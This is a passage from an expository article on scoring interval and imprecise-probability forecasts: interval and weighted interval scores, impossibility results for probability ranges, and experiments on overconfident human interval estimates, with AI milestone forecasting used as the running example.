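This difficulty disappears once the request fixes the two quantiles. In the example, the forecaster with the shortest interval answered a question whose answers the interval score doesn't evaluate. Askanazi and colleagues accept that such scores are reasonable when the researcher knows the quantiles, which needn't be symmetric. For the 2% and 92% quantiles, the penalty is 1/0.02 = 50 for each year the outcome falls below the interval and 1/0.08 = 12.5 for each year it falls above.

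Brehmer and Gneiting showed that, for the classes of distributions they studied, the loss function that Askanazi and colleagues wanted for the shortest interval doesn't exist. They therefore recommend asking for the equal-tailed interval, which also remains equal-tailed after a change of scale. For example, if the outcomes are squared, squaring the ends of the old equal-tailed interval gives the new one, but doing the same to a shortest interval may not give the shortest.

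This reply helps whoever designs the next survey. But if past respondents were asked for "a 90% interval" and never said which kind they meant, the researcher still has to assume a convention. The resulting ranking may reflect that convention more than the forecasters' knowledge, especially if the distributions are lopsided.

### Several intervals at once

To recover some of the detail that a single interval leaves out, the weighted interval score combines intervals at several levels with the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the formula for K intervals and a median m:

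[½|y − m| + sum of (α/2) × (interval score at that level)] / (K + ½)

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the interval score, so each interval contributes the sum of its two quantile losses. The weighted interval score is then twice the average quantile loss over the stated quantiles. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss averaged over every level from 0 to 1, so the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS as the forecaster states more quantiles at evenly spaced levels.

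The earlier example of a distribution over dates had a median at the end of 2031 and an 80% interval from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2036, the median misses by 5 years and the interval score is 13, so the weighted score is:

(0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 13) / 1.5 = 2.5 years

An arrival at the end of 2043 would give an interval score of 13 + 10 × 3 = 43 and a weighted score of 6.9 years.

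The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in the United States, asked teams for the median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. Earlier influenza contests had asked for the probability of each range in a fixed list. Suitable ranges were hard to define in advance for COVID-19 because the numbers varied widely between places and over time.

These 23 quantiles are not quite evenly spaced because the Hub added extra ones in the tails. For a calibrated normal forecast, the expected weighted score is 0.50σ, compared with 0.56σ for the CRPS. The difference is harmless in a contest where everyone states the same quantiles, but scores based on different sets of quantiles aren't directly comparable.

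*EpiFlow*, a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the weighted interval score as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

*EpiFlow* (2026) and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) both use it with 11 intervals, and the second adds a separate interval score for the 80% interval.

The weighted score is the sum of a width term and penalties for outcomes above and below the intervals, which helps explain why one forecaster beats another. Bracher and colleagues applied it to one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from the 2016/2017 season. Two models, KCDE and SARIMA, had intervals of similar width, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses. KCDE therefore averaged 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA 0.35, where lower is better. Coverage alone would have put SARIMA first, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes,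 which is closer to 80% than KCDE's 100%. A single season is limited evidence about either model.

Across 26 models from the same season, the weighted interval score agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS. It agreed less well with the logarithmic score, partly because two models did fairly well under the weighted interval score and very badly under the logarithmic score. Their forecasts had roughly the right centre but too little probability in the tails. The same three models were best under all the scores.

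Bracher and colleagues show how the logarithmic score and the weighted interval score can disagree, using two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed. The first has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. Lower is better for both scores. If the outcome is 190, far above both averages, the first forecast has a slightly better logarithmic score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider spread makes 190 less surprising. The second has a better weighted interval score, 87.8 to 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first. Bracher and colleagues consider the second more useful for such planning, but accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided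 forecast would have severe consequences.

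## Scoring a set of outcomes or a set of probabilities

The interval score requires each end of the interval to be a known quantile, so it doesn't apply to an outcome set with a gap in the middle, such as "by the end of 2028 or after the end of 2035". Evaluators can penalize the size of such a set and add a fixed penalty for a miss, but this rule doesn't reward forecasters for achieving a stated coverage. Probability sets, such as "between 10% and 50%", are even harder to score, because no continuous, single-number score can ensure that a forecaster's only best report is the range they believe.

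### Size plus a fixed penalty for a miss

Suppose the penalty is the size of the set in years, plus c if the outcome falls outside it. The expected penalty is:

size of the set + c × (1 − probability of the set)

Adding a short stretch of h years around a date y increases the size of the set by h. It also lowers the chance of a miss by f(y)h, where f(y) is the forecast's density at that date, so the expected penalty for a miss falls by c × f(y)h. This is worthwhile if f(y) is above 1/c. The best report is therefore the set of all dates whose density exceeds 1/c, whether or not they form a single interval.

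The rule fixes the density threshold, and the coverage follows from it. With c = 10, the best set contains the dates where the forecaster's density is above 10% per year. For normal forecasts, this produces the following reports.

| Standard deviation (years) | Width of best interval (years) | Coverage | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 76% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 55% | 9.0 |
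| 5 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The best interval is shorter for a standard deviation of 3 years than for one of 2 years, although the forecaster is less certain. Above about 4 years, even the peak of the bell curve is below the threshold, and the best report is an interval of zero width. Such an interval suggests great confidence, although under this rule it can mean that the forecaster knows very little. At 5 years, the expected penalty is 10 for the zero-width interval and 17.4 for the central 90% interval. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) described this problem in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*.

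One remedy is to use a penalty for size that levels off. If the penalty is size/(size + 10), and the penalty for a miss is 1, the best intervals for standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 years have coverages of 96%, 94% and 95%, and none collapses. The coverage still depends on the forecast, so obtaining exactly 80% coverage would require a different method.

Sets with gaps show how sensitive the original rule is to the choice of c. Suppose that, at the start of 2027, a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027–2028, 20% in 2029–2035 and 50% in 2036–2050, with the probability spread evenly within each period. The densities are 15%, 2.9% and 3.3% per year.

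| Penalty for a miss | Best report | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2027–2028 | 30% |
| 32 | 2027–2028 and 2036–2050 | 80% |
| 40 | 2027–2050 | 100% |

Only a penalty between 30 and 35 makes the 80% set the best report, and the evaluator would have to know the forecast to find that range. The example stops at 2050 because "after the end of 2035" has infinite length if it has no final date, and "never" has no length. To score sets that include "after 2050 or never", the evaluator would need to choose how many years that outcome counts as.

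Scoring the stated 80% as a yes-or-no forecast avoids the penalty for size. But forecasters who choose their own sets could then get a Brier score near zero by choosing sets that are almost certain to contain the outcome and stating a probability near 100%. It is safer for the evaluator to fix the periods in advance and ask for a probability for each. The forecaster in the example would answer 30%, 20% and 50%, and the evaluator could use any strictly proper score for several outcomes.

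### Reporting a whole set or one member

Sometimes a question has several equally correct answers, and the evaluator must decide whether forecasters should give one or all of them. Suppose a milestone will arrive at the start of either 2028 or 2032, with equal chances. Every date from one to the other is then a median. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and Other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo, Hlavinová and Rudloff, 2021) calls a report of one median "selective" and a report of all of them "exhaustive". It proves that, under mild conditions, a quantity with several possible correct values can have a strictly proper score for selective reports or for exhaustive ones, but not for both.

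The quantile loss works for selective reports of the median, since every median has the same lowest expected penalty. No score works for exhaustive reports. If the chance of 2028 is slightly above 50%, 2028 is the only median, so a strictly proper score must give "2028" a lower expected penalty than "2028 to 2032". Expected penalties change continuously with the chance, so when the chance falls to exactly 50%, "2028" must still be at least as good as the longer report. But at 50% a strictly proper score would have to give the longer report a lower expected penalty.

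The rule that penalizes a set's size is meant for exhaustive reports. Its expected score is highest when the forecaster reports all the dates above the density threshold, and a single date from that set scores no better on average than an empty set. An outcome set with a stated coverage also needs to be reported in full, because the stated probability applies to the whole set.

### The impossibility theorem

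The interval score doesn't suit a probability set, because the set has no coverage, and using that score would reward vagueness. If an event has a chance between 10% and 90%, such as 30%, the 10% quantile of the outcome (0 or 1) is 0 and the 90% quantile is 1, so the best "80% interval" runs from 0 to 1.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no other formula will do the job either. A strictly proper score for ranges would make the forecaster's own range the only acceptable report. No such score exists under these assumptions:

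- The forecast consists of a lower and an upper probability for an event.
- The penalty is a real number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome.
- The penalty changes continuously as either end of the range moves.
- A forecaster with a single probability minimizes the expected penalty.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, give a more general version with a short proof. If two ranges have the same penalty when the event happens, one of them must be at least as good as the other when it doesn't, and so at least as good in either case. Someone who believes the other range has no reason to reject the range that is at least as good. A strictly proper score would therefore need to give every range a different penalty when the event happens.

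But a range has two ends and a penalty is one number, so a penalty that changes continuously with the range must be the same for some two different ranges. Suppose that when the event happens, "10% to 50%" has a penalty of 0.3 and "20% to 60%" has a penalty of 0.2. We can get from the first range to the second by raising the lower end and then the upper end, or by raising the upper end first. The penalty must equal 0.25 somewhere on each route. The routes share only their first and last ranges, so the two ranges with a penalty of 0.25 are different.

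Allowing occasional jumps in the penalty doesn't help. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that every region of ranges, however small, would have to contain jumps. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Their version also weakens the fourth assumption, requiring only that a forecaster who accepts one report also accepts any report that does at least as well whatever happens.

### The forecaster who admits every probability

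*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a similar result without assuming continuity, but it uses a stricter definition of a proper score. Under every probability in a forecaster's set, reporting that set must have an expected score at least as good as that of any other report.

Write S(R, p) for the expected penalty of report R when the event's chance is p, and consider a forecaster who admits every probability from 0% to 100%. Call this report "anything". Since every p is in the forecaster's set, "anything" must do at least as well as the exact report p:

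S(anything, p) ≤ S(p, p)

Another forecaster believes that the probability is exactly p. For this forecaster, the exact report must do at least as well as "anything":

S(p, p) ≤ S(anything, p)

The two expected penalties are therefore equal for every p. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 100% receives no penalty if the event happens, and a forecast of 0% receives none if it doesn't. "Anything" would have to match both of these scores, so its penalty would be zero whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting it, and would then do better by saying "anything".

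The argument extends to any report R whose set contains a probability p strictly between 0% and 100%. At p, a forecaster who believes R must expect it to do at least as well as "anything", and a forecaster who admits every probability must expect the reverse, so the two reports have the same expected penalty. "Anything" must also do at least as well as R at 0% and at 100%, and therefore whichever outcome occurs. Since the expected penalty at p gives weight to both outcomes, the two reports can tie only if they receive the same penalty as each other whichever outcome occurs. The penalty can therefore depend on the outcome but not on the report, so no score of this kind can be strictly proper. A minor exception is a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which the score could penalize more heavily when it is wrong.

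Singh and colleagues' requirement is strict. A forecaster who allows both 10% and 50% as probabilities will seldom find one option that is best under both, whether choosing a forecast or deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The conclusion of the 2012 theorem is harder to avoid because the theorem requires much less of the forecaster.

### Scoring the range as a single probability

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler respond by giving up strictness. They require forecasters to find their own probability set acceptable, but allow them to find other sets acceptable too. They also add conditions on the score, such as requiring a set to score better than another if all its members are closer to the truth. They then prove that the score of any probability set must equal the score of one probability between its ends.

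A range must be scored like the same single probability whether or not the event happens. Suppose that under the Brier score, "10% to 50%" were scored like 30% if the event happened (a penalty of 0.49) and like 40% if it did not (0.16). A forecast of 35% would have lower penalties in both cases, 0.4225 and 0.1225, so nobody should report the range. If the range were instead scored like 40% when the event happened and like 30% when it did not, its penalties would be 0.36 and 0.09. The range would then beat 35% in both cases, so someone who believed 35% should not report 35%.

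The simplest way to score a range of probabilities is to score its midpoint. "10% to 50%" then gets the same score as 30%, and "0% to 100%" the same score as 50%, so forecasters have no incentive to reveal how wide their range is. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the width reflects the quality of the evidence. A person who has tossed a coin many times and judges it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it, even if both give heads a probability of 50%. This is a reasonable account of what a range means, but an evaluator who scores midpoints can't reward forecasters for stating the width honestly.

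The philosopher Jim Joyce prefers to give up scoring each forecast with a single number. On one version of this view, the penalty for a range is the set of penalties for all the probabilities in it. For a forecast of 10% to 50%, the Brier score would be 0.25 to 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 to 0.25 if it didn't. Many forecasts would then be impossible to rank. Seidenfeld and colleagues also give up the single number, but they keep a definite ranking by using a lexicographic score, in which a second number matters only when the first is tied. This score is strictly proper only for forecasters who follow particular decision rules.

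### Two kinds of error

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) scores a set of probabilities by the bets it recommends, which are those with an expected payoff of at least zero under every probability in the set. The score adds up penalties over all possible bets, both for recommended bets that lose and for winning bets that the set fails to recommend. Larger losses and larger missed gains get larger penalties.

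A simplified version for a yes-or-no event uses one bet for the event and one against it at every price from 0 to 1. At price t, the first bet costs t and pays 1 if the event happens. The range from l to u recommends it if t is at most l, and recommends the opposite bet if t is at least u. Let a be the weight on losing bets and b the weight on missed gains. Adding up over all prices gives:

½[a(1 − u)² + b(1 − l)²] if the event happens

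½[al² + bu²] if it does not

With a = b = 1, this is the average of the two ends' Brier scores. A forecaster who believes a single probability then does best by reporting only that probability. Konek proves this for his general rules when the penalty is proportional to the gain or loss and treats all outcomes alike. As with the elementary scores, other weights give the other strictly proper scores for single events.

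Ranges become worthwhile if the scoring rule penalizes losing bets more than missed gains. In the simplified rule with a = 3 and b = 1, someone who believes the probability is exactly 25% minimizes the expected penalty by reporting "10% to 50%". That range has a penalty of 0.78 if the event happens and 0.14 if it doesn't. The range "20% to 40%" has penalties of 0.86 and 0.14, so a forecaster who believes the narrower range would do at least as well by widening it. These weights suit only ranges in which the odds at the upper end are nine times the odds at the lower end, as they are for 10% (1 to 9) and 50% (1 to 1).

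Konek's aim is more modest than strict propriety. He wants every coherent probability set to have some score that rules out incoherent sets and under which no alternative is sure to do better. He says the paper only makes progress towards this. His conference poster reports a result by Van Camp that limits one approach. If the penalties for separate bets must combine in a certain way (super-additivity), each penalty can depend only on what the bet pays in the outcome that occurs. Such penalties suit only a limited class of sets. For an evaluator comparing many forecasters, the larger problem is that a score chosen to suit one person's range may encourage another to report a range they don't believe.

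### Scores tied to a decision

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that one can't evaluate a probability set without knowing what the user will do with it. They assume the user chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set, and they score the forecast by the loss that results. Suppose a precaution costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100. If the forecast is "10% to 50%", the expected loss without the precaution could be as high as 50, so the user pays for the precaution and the score is 20 whether or not the event happens. Every range with an upper end above 20% gets the same score. The score measures how useful the forecast was for this decision, but it doesn't give the forecaster a strict incentive to report the true range.

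They also assume that events come from a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and they take the worst case over that set when averaging over events. For example, the data might come from groups with different chances. Suppose the chances range from 10% to 50%, and the user must choose a number that will receive a Brier score. Choosing 50% gives an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever the chance, while choosing 30% could give one as high as 0.29. The best choice in the worst case is 50%, so the single forecast "50%" does as well as the full range.

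A user with a different loss might need the lower end of the range. For a company whose investment pays off only if the event happens, the worst case is 10%, and a forecast of "50%" would mislead it. Fröhlich and Williamson find that a forecaster who doesn't know the user's losses in advance may need to give a range.

The example also shows that a forecast can score well without being calibrated. If the groups are equally large and have chances of 10% and 50%, the event happens 30% of the time, so "50%" isn't calibrated in the ordinary sense even though it has the best worst-case score. Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration for probability sets relative to the data and the decision, and ask whether the uncertainty in the forecast is appropriate. They find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated in this sense either. For single probabilities, the forecast with the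 best score is also calibrated.

A simpler test would group all the events forecast at "10% to 50%" and check that between 10% and 50% of them happened. This test is weak because someone who always says "0% to 100%" cannot fail. It also can't distinguish a group of events that all have a 30% chance from a mixture of events with chances of 10% and 50%.

Singh and colleagues extend the decision-based approach to users who are not pessimists. The user first announces a rule for combining the probabilities in a set, such as taking their average or the worst case. The forecaster then reports a set, the user acts on it, and the forecaster receives a share of the user's gains. Honesty is a best response because it leads the user to take the action that is best for the forecaster's true set under the announced rule. But under every rule that respects unanimous preferences, some other report does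 equally well. If the user always takes the midpoint, for example, "30%" and "10% to 50%" lead to the same action.

To make the full range matter, Singh and colleagues have the user choose the rule at random after receiving the forecast. The forecaster knows only how likely each rule is. In the simplest case, the user draws a number w between 0 and 1, uses the probability l + w(u − l), and pays the forecaster according to that probability's Brier score. If w = 0.25, "10% to 50%" becomes 20%. Suppose a forecaster believes "10% to 50%" and, for each w, calculates the expected penalty using the probability that w picks from that range. Reporting "20% to 40%" instead then raises the expected penalty by 0.0033 on average over w.

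That last condition is the proposal's main weakness. The forecaster has to evaluate the report with a probability that depends on a random draw, even though the draw has nothing to do with the event. Someone who settled on 30% for every draw would report "30%" rather than "10% to 50%", because the expected penalty is 0.21 for the first and 0.223 for the second. The method also works only for decisions in which each probability calls for a different action. A choice between paying and not paying shows only which side of the threshold the probability is on.

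### Asking which forecasts are acceptable

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep ordinary strictly proper scores for single probabilities. They ask which single forecasts someone with a probability set would find acceptable under such a score. The answer depends on the forecaster's decision rule:

- Under E-admissibility, a forecast is acceptable if it is the best one for at least one probability in the set. The acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set.
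- Under maximality, a forecast is acceptable unless another one is better for every probability in the set. The acceptable forecasts include everything between the ends of the set, so any gaps disappear.
- Under Γ-maximin, the only acceptable forecast is the one with the best worst case. For the Brier score, this is 50% if the range includes it, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 50%.

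In an example from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler where the gaps matter, someone finds a coin outside a factory that makes only two kinds of coin, one with a 25% chance of heads and the other with a 75% chance. E-admissibility recovers the set of just those two numbers, while maximality gives every value from 25% to 75%. Γ-maximin gives 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of coin.

Filling gaps can also change what experts agree on. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, one expert gives two events chances of 40% and 20%, another gives them 60% and 80%, and both consider the events independent. Averaging the experts' joint forecasts gives each event a chance of 50%, but the chance that both happen is 28% instead of the 25% that independence requires. Learning that the second event had happened would therefore raise the chance of the first from 50% to 56%.

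The results for E-admissibility and maximality hold under every strictly proper score, but the Γ-maximin forecast depends on the score. For the range from 40% to 70%, that forecast is 50% under the Brier score and about 58% under another strictly proper score in the paper.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method doesn't assign a score to the whole set. The drawback is that a forecaster has to list every acceptable forecast, and the score gives no incentive to complete the list. Someone asked for a single forecast would reveal only one member of the set. The method describes what a forecaster believes but doesn't measure which of two forecasters did better.

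### Scoring "between 10% and 50% by the end of 2028"

When 2028 ends, an evaluator can still score the ends of this range, score a single probability, or compare the decisions the range would have led to. The table gives Brier scores for the first two.

| What the evaluator scores | Milestone has arrived | Milestone has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Upper end, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
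| Average score of the two ends | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Midpoint, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The average score for the two ends is always higher than the midpoint's by the square of half the width, here 0.2² = 0.04. Averaging the ends therefore penalizes width, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would state just the midpoint.

It is more informative to score the two ends of each probability range separately, as if they came from two forecasters answering many questions. If both ends have a lower average Brier score than a rival, so does the midpoint or any other fixed weighted average of them, because the Brier score of a weighted average of two forecasts is never higher than the same weighted average of their scores. If the rival's average score falls between those of the two ends, the ranking depends on which point in each range one takes as the forecast.

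Scoring each range at its midpoint gives a definite ranking, but the midpoint can be calculated in more than one way. The midpoint of 10% and 50% is 30% if we average the probabilities, but 25% if we take the geometric mean of the odds, since 1 to 9 and 1 to 1 give 1 to 3. An evaluator can avoid this choice by asking each forecaster in advance for a single probability as well as a range. A strictly proper score then gives forecasters an incentive to report that probability honestly, although it does not assess the width of the range.

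An evaluator can compare the decisions that forecasts lead to without reducing a range to its midpoint if the user's threshold for acting lies outside the range. With a range of 10% to 50%, someone who can prevent a loss of 100 by paying 5 should pay at every probability in the range, and someone who would have to pay 60 should not. A rival forecast of 20% leads to the same decisions, so neither forecast does better for these users. If the precaution costs 40, the rival's user doesn't pay, but someone with the range needs a decision rule. A user who plans for the worst case pays and wastes 40 if the milestone doesn't arrive, while one who uses the midpoint doesn't pay and loses 100 if it does. The evaluator can average such losses over many events, but the resulting ranking depends on the decision rule paired with each forecast, and a different rule may reverse the order.

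## Experiments on how people give and choose intervals

The interval score rewards forecasters who report the quantiles they believe. In experiments, though, people's intervals usually contain the truth much less often than requested. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes a classic experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals, and 42% of the intervals missed the true value. Warnings to widen the intervals had little effect. People may be too sure of what they know, or they may give narrow intervals because they expect listeners to prefer them.

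### Which estimate readers prefer

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies of readers' preferences among interval estimates. In one question, participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and were told that the correct answer was 159. Only the wider estimate contained the answer, but 90% of participants preferred the narrower one.

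Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by the normalized error, |t − m|/g, where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the estimate and g is its width. This compares the error with the precision claimed, and it is 1.4 for "140–150" and 0.06 for "50–300". Widening an estimate improves its accuracy by this measure but makes it less informative, because informativeness depends only on the width.

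A simple formula with these properties is:

penalty = |t − m|/g + k log g

Here k is the weight a reader puts on informativeness. The narrower United Nations estimate has the lower penalty for any reader with k above 0.415.

The interval score also allows a narrow miss to beat a wide hit, depending on the coverage requested. Lower scores are better.

| Coverage requested | Score for "140–150" | Score for "50–300" |
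|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 250 |
| 90% | 190 | 250 |
| 95% | 370 | 250 |
| 98% | 910 | 250 |

Most participants chose the estimate that has the better interval score for any coverage below 92.5% and the worse score for any coverage above it.

The trade-off formula gives forecasters a different incentive. If D is the average distance between t and m, the expected penalty is D/g + k log g, which is lowest when g = D/k. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, D is about 0.80σ. A reader with k above 0.415 therefore does best with an interval narrower than 1.92σ, which has less than 66% coverage. A forecaster trying to please that reader would give such an interval even if the question asked for 95% coverage.

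### How people set the width

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster looked at the people who give the estimates. They put the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, to three groups:

- 44 University of Chicago students answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. They chose among scales with different units, such as decades or centuries, and marked one unit.
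- 43 people gave 95% intervals.
- 44 people gave a best guess and a "plus or minus" error.

The intervals contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The first figure falls to 46% without the answers that covered the whole range on offer, which were certain to contain the truth. Asking for 95% coverage didn't produce significantly wider intervals than the other two instructions. That could be because people want to be informative whatever the instructions, or because they don't know how to turn "95%" into a width.

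To reach 95% coverage, the median person in the second group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide, and even the best would have had to make them 5 times as wide. If the interval for the US population were 200–260 million, making it 5 times as wide would give 80–380 million, and making it 17 times as wide would put the lower end below zero.

The widths were still informative. When the students in the first group chose the finest scale, 56% of their intervals were right. Only 5% would have been right if they had used that scale for every best guess, so they tended to be precise when they knew more. In all three groups, wider intervals tended to have larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 for the logarithms of width and error. Some of that correlation may come from the questions, since both widths and errors tend to be larger for larger quantities. Yaniv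 and Foster suggest treating an interval's width as a rough prediction of the error, rather than treating the interval as a range that almost certainly contains the answer.

Narrower intervals are weak evidence that one forecaster knows more than another. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) reports that people who gave narrower intervals had lower coverage, while questions with narrower average intervals had higher coverage. People make small errors and give narrow intervals on easy questions, but one person may give narrower intervals than another out of habit.

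### Do people believe their own intervals?

If people narrow their intervals to make them useful, they should be less confident in them than they were asked to be. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer instead of producing their own interval.

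Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. They often gave answers they weren't confident enough about, because a sufficiently safe answer would have been too vague. This happened most when they knew little. A "don't know" option let them avoid giving an answer that was either too uncertain or too vague. Forecasting surveys that require an interval from everyone may therefore collect narrow intervals from people who would rather not answer.

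Inconsistent widths also lower coverage. Suppose someone's 80% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and the rest are 50% too wide. For normal forecasts, the narrow intervals have 48% coverage and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that such variation explains some of the shortfall. The main cause was that intervals were too narrow overall, sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration required.

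### A range, two points or a set of bins

Soll and Klayman also replaced the request for an 80% interval with requests for two numbers, one with a 90% chance that the truth was above it and one with a 90% chance that the truth was below it. According to *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), this modestly reduced overconfidence. It also specifies which 80% interval to give, the one with a 10% chance of the truth falling on each side, as the interval score requires.

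Haran and colleagues went further by dividing the whole range of possible answers into bins. Participants gave each bin a probability, and the probabilities had to total 100%. The researchers then built a 90% interval from each person's answers, starting with the most probable bin and adding its neighbours. They compared these intervals with 90% intervals that people stated directly.

| Task | Participants | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, intervals from bins |
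|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, everyone also answered the two-point question. The resulting intervals had the same coverage as the stated intervals, 74%, but were wider on average (33°F versus 24°F). Eight very wide answers accounted for much of the difference.

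The temperature figures are weak evidence about calibration in general. Every participant in the Pittsburgh experiment forecast a temperature that turned out to be between 67°F and 73°F, so a heatwave could have made nearly all of them wrong at once. The comparison between formats is more informative because both were tested on the same weather. The election experiment is stronger evidence because its answers were spread across a century.

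The bins did not improve people's best guesses, since the midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments. In the election experiment, coverage was higher but the intervals were twice as wide, at 36 years against 18. Haran and colleagues did not calculate a proper score. At 90% coverage, each year outside the interval adds the same penalty as 20 years of width, so the wider intervals score better if they reduce the average miss by more than 0.9 years, counting hits as zero. If the extra width only brought another 23% of the answers inside, those answers would need to have been at least four years outside on average. That seems plausible, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

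People also gave wider intervals in the usual format after answering with bins. The average width rose from 16 to 21 years, perhaps because the bin task had made people consider more possibilities. Winman and colleagues had tried a different remedy, showing people a series of wider or narrower intervals until the probability they assigned to one matched the target. This reduced overconfidence, but people went back to narrow intervals when they returned to the usual format.

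The number of bins also affects the width of people's intervals. In the Washington experiment, people who saw 20 bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people who saw 10. The 20-bin group used more bins, but not twice as many, so their intervals were narrower. A survey with finer bins could therefore produce more confident forecasts from people with the same beliefs.

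### Later tests of the bin format

Asking people to assign probabilities to bins doesn't reliably remove overconfidence. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, used this format in three experiments about quantities with known distributions. One question was how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. A calibrated answer has to allow for both the differences between commuters and the respondent's ignorance of the city's average. People's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, so they left too little room for their own ignorance.

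For example, suppose commuting times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and people's guesses at the average were typically off by 6 minutes. The calibrated standard deviation would be √(8² + 6²) = 10 minutes. Someone who stated 8 minutes would describe the variation among commuters correctly, but their 90% intervals would have 81% coverage. Soll and colleagues found that people knew their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to account for this in the distribution.

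The on-screen design also affects people's answers. In *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, Hu and Simmons (2024) compared entering probabilities for bins with sliders and with Distribution Builder, a tool in which people construct a histogram. Their ten studies had between 974 and 1,905 participants each. Answers were usually more accurate with Distribution Builder, except when the correct distribution looked right-skewed on the screen, with most of its probability in the lower bins.

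In one study, Hu and Simmons reversed the order of the sliders. They measured error by the largest gap between the stated and correct cumulative probabilities. With the reversed order, the average error was lower for left-skewed distributions (0.18 versus 0.22) and higher for right-skewed ones (0.23 versus 0.20). This would happen if people gave too much probability to the sliders they reached first.

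Seven of the ten studies measured error against a known distribution in this way. Another asked 1,564 people to predict four quantities, each with a single correct value. Its main measure was the probability people put in the correct bin, which is the linear score and rewards false certainty. Its second measure was the average distance from the correct bin. This is the first half of the CRPS formula, without the correction for spread, so it also favours distributions that are too narrow. Distribution Builder did better on both measures, but a proper score could rank the two formats differently.

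### Paying people by a proper rule

Few experiments have paid people according to a proper rule for intervals. Krawczyk (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, based a reward on asymmetric losses that people minimize by reporting the correct quantiles. The interval score uses the same kind of losses. People who received this reward gave wider intervals. We would expect this if people without a reward sacrifice accuracy to sound informative, but payment may also make people think harder.

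Evidence on whether rewards improve other kinds of forecast is mixed. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) cite an early experiment in which rewards improved the calibration of probabilities. In another experiment, researchers inferred Americans' confidence from how much they valued a gamble on their own answers. The participants appeared more overconfident by this measure than when they stated their confidence directly.

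A scoring rule can be formally proper without producing honest answers. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a rule that converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a participant's attitude to risk shouldn't matter. Participants' behaviour violated two weak conditions that an effective incentive should meet. An online experiment by the economist Burdea suggests this may be because the quality of answers depends less on whether the rule is formally proper than on whether people understand the task and make an effort. A clear question may therefore improve survey answers more than a sophisticated payment rule would.

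### Experts and unprecedented events

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Yaniv and Foster cite a 1992 study in which business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries. Between 38% and 58% of the intervals contained the true value, similar to the rate for lay people. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) describes the results of earlier comparisons between experts and novices as mixed.

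Expertise can still be useful when coverage is low. Yaniv and Foster suggest that experts may make smaller errors but also give narrower intervals, so their coverage is no higher than that of novices. If an expert's errors and interval widths are both half those of a novice, the two have the same coverage, but the expert's interval score is half as high.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different questions or rewards can show how those differences affect people's reports, but not that the effects would be equally large among AI researchers, whose surveys use some of the same formats. People estimating a temperature or an election date have seen many similar quantities, and the range of plausible answers is fairly clear. An unprecedented AI milestone has no obvious latest date at which to end the last bin, and it may never be reached.

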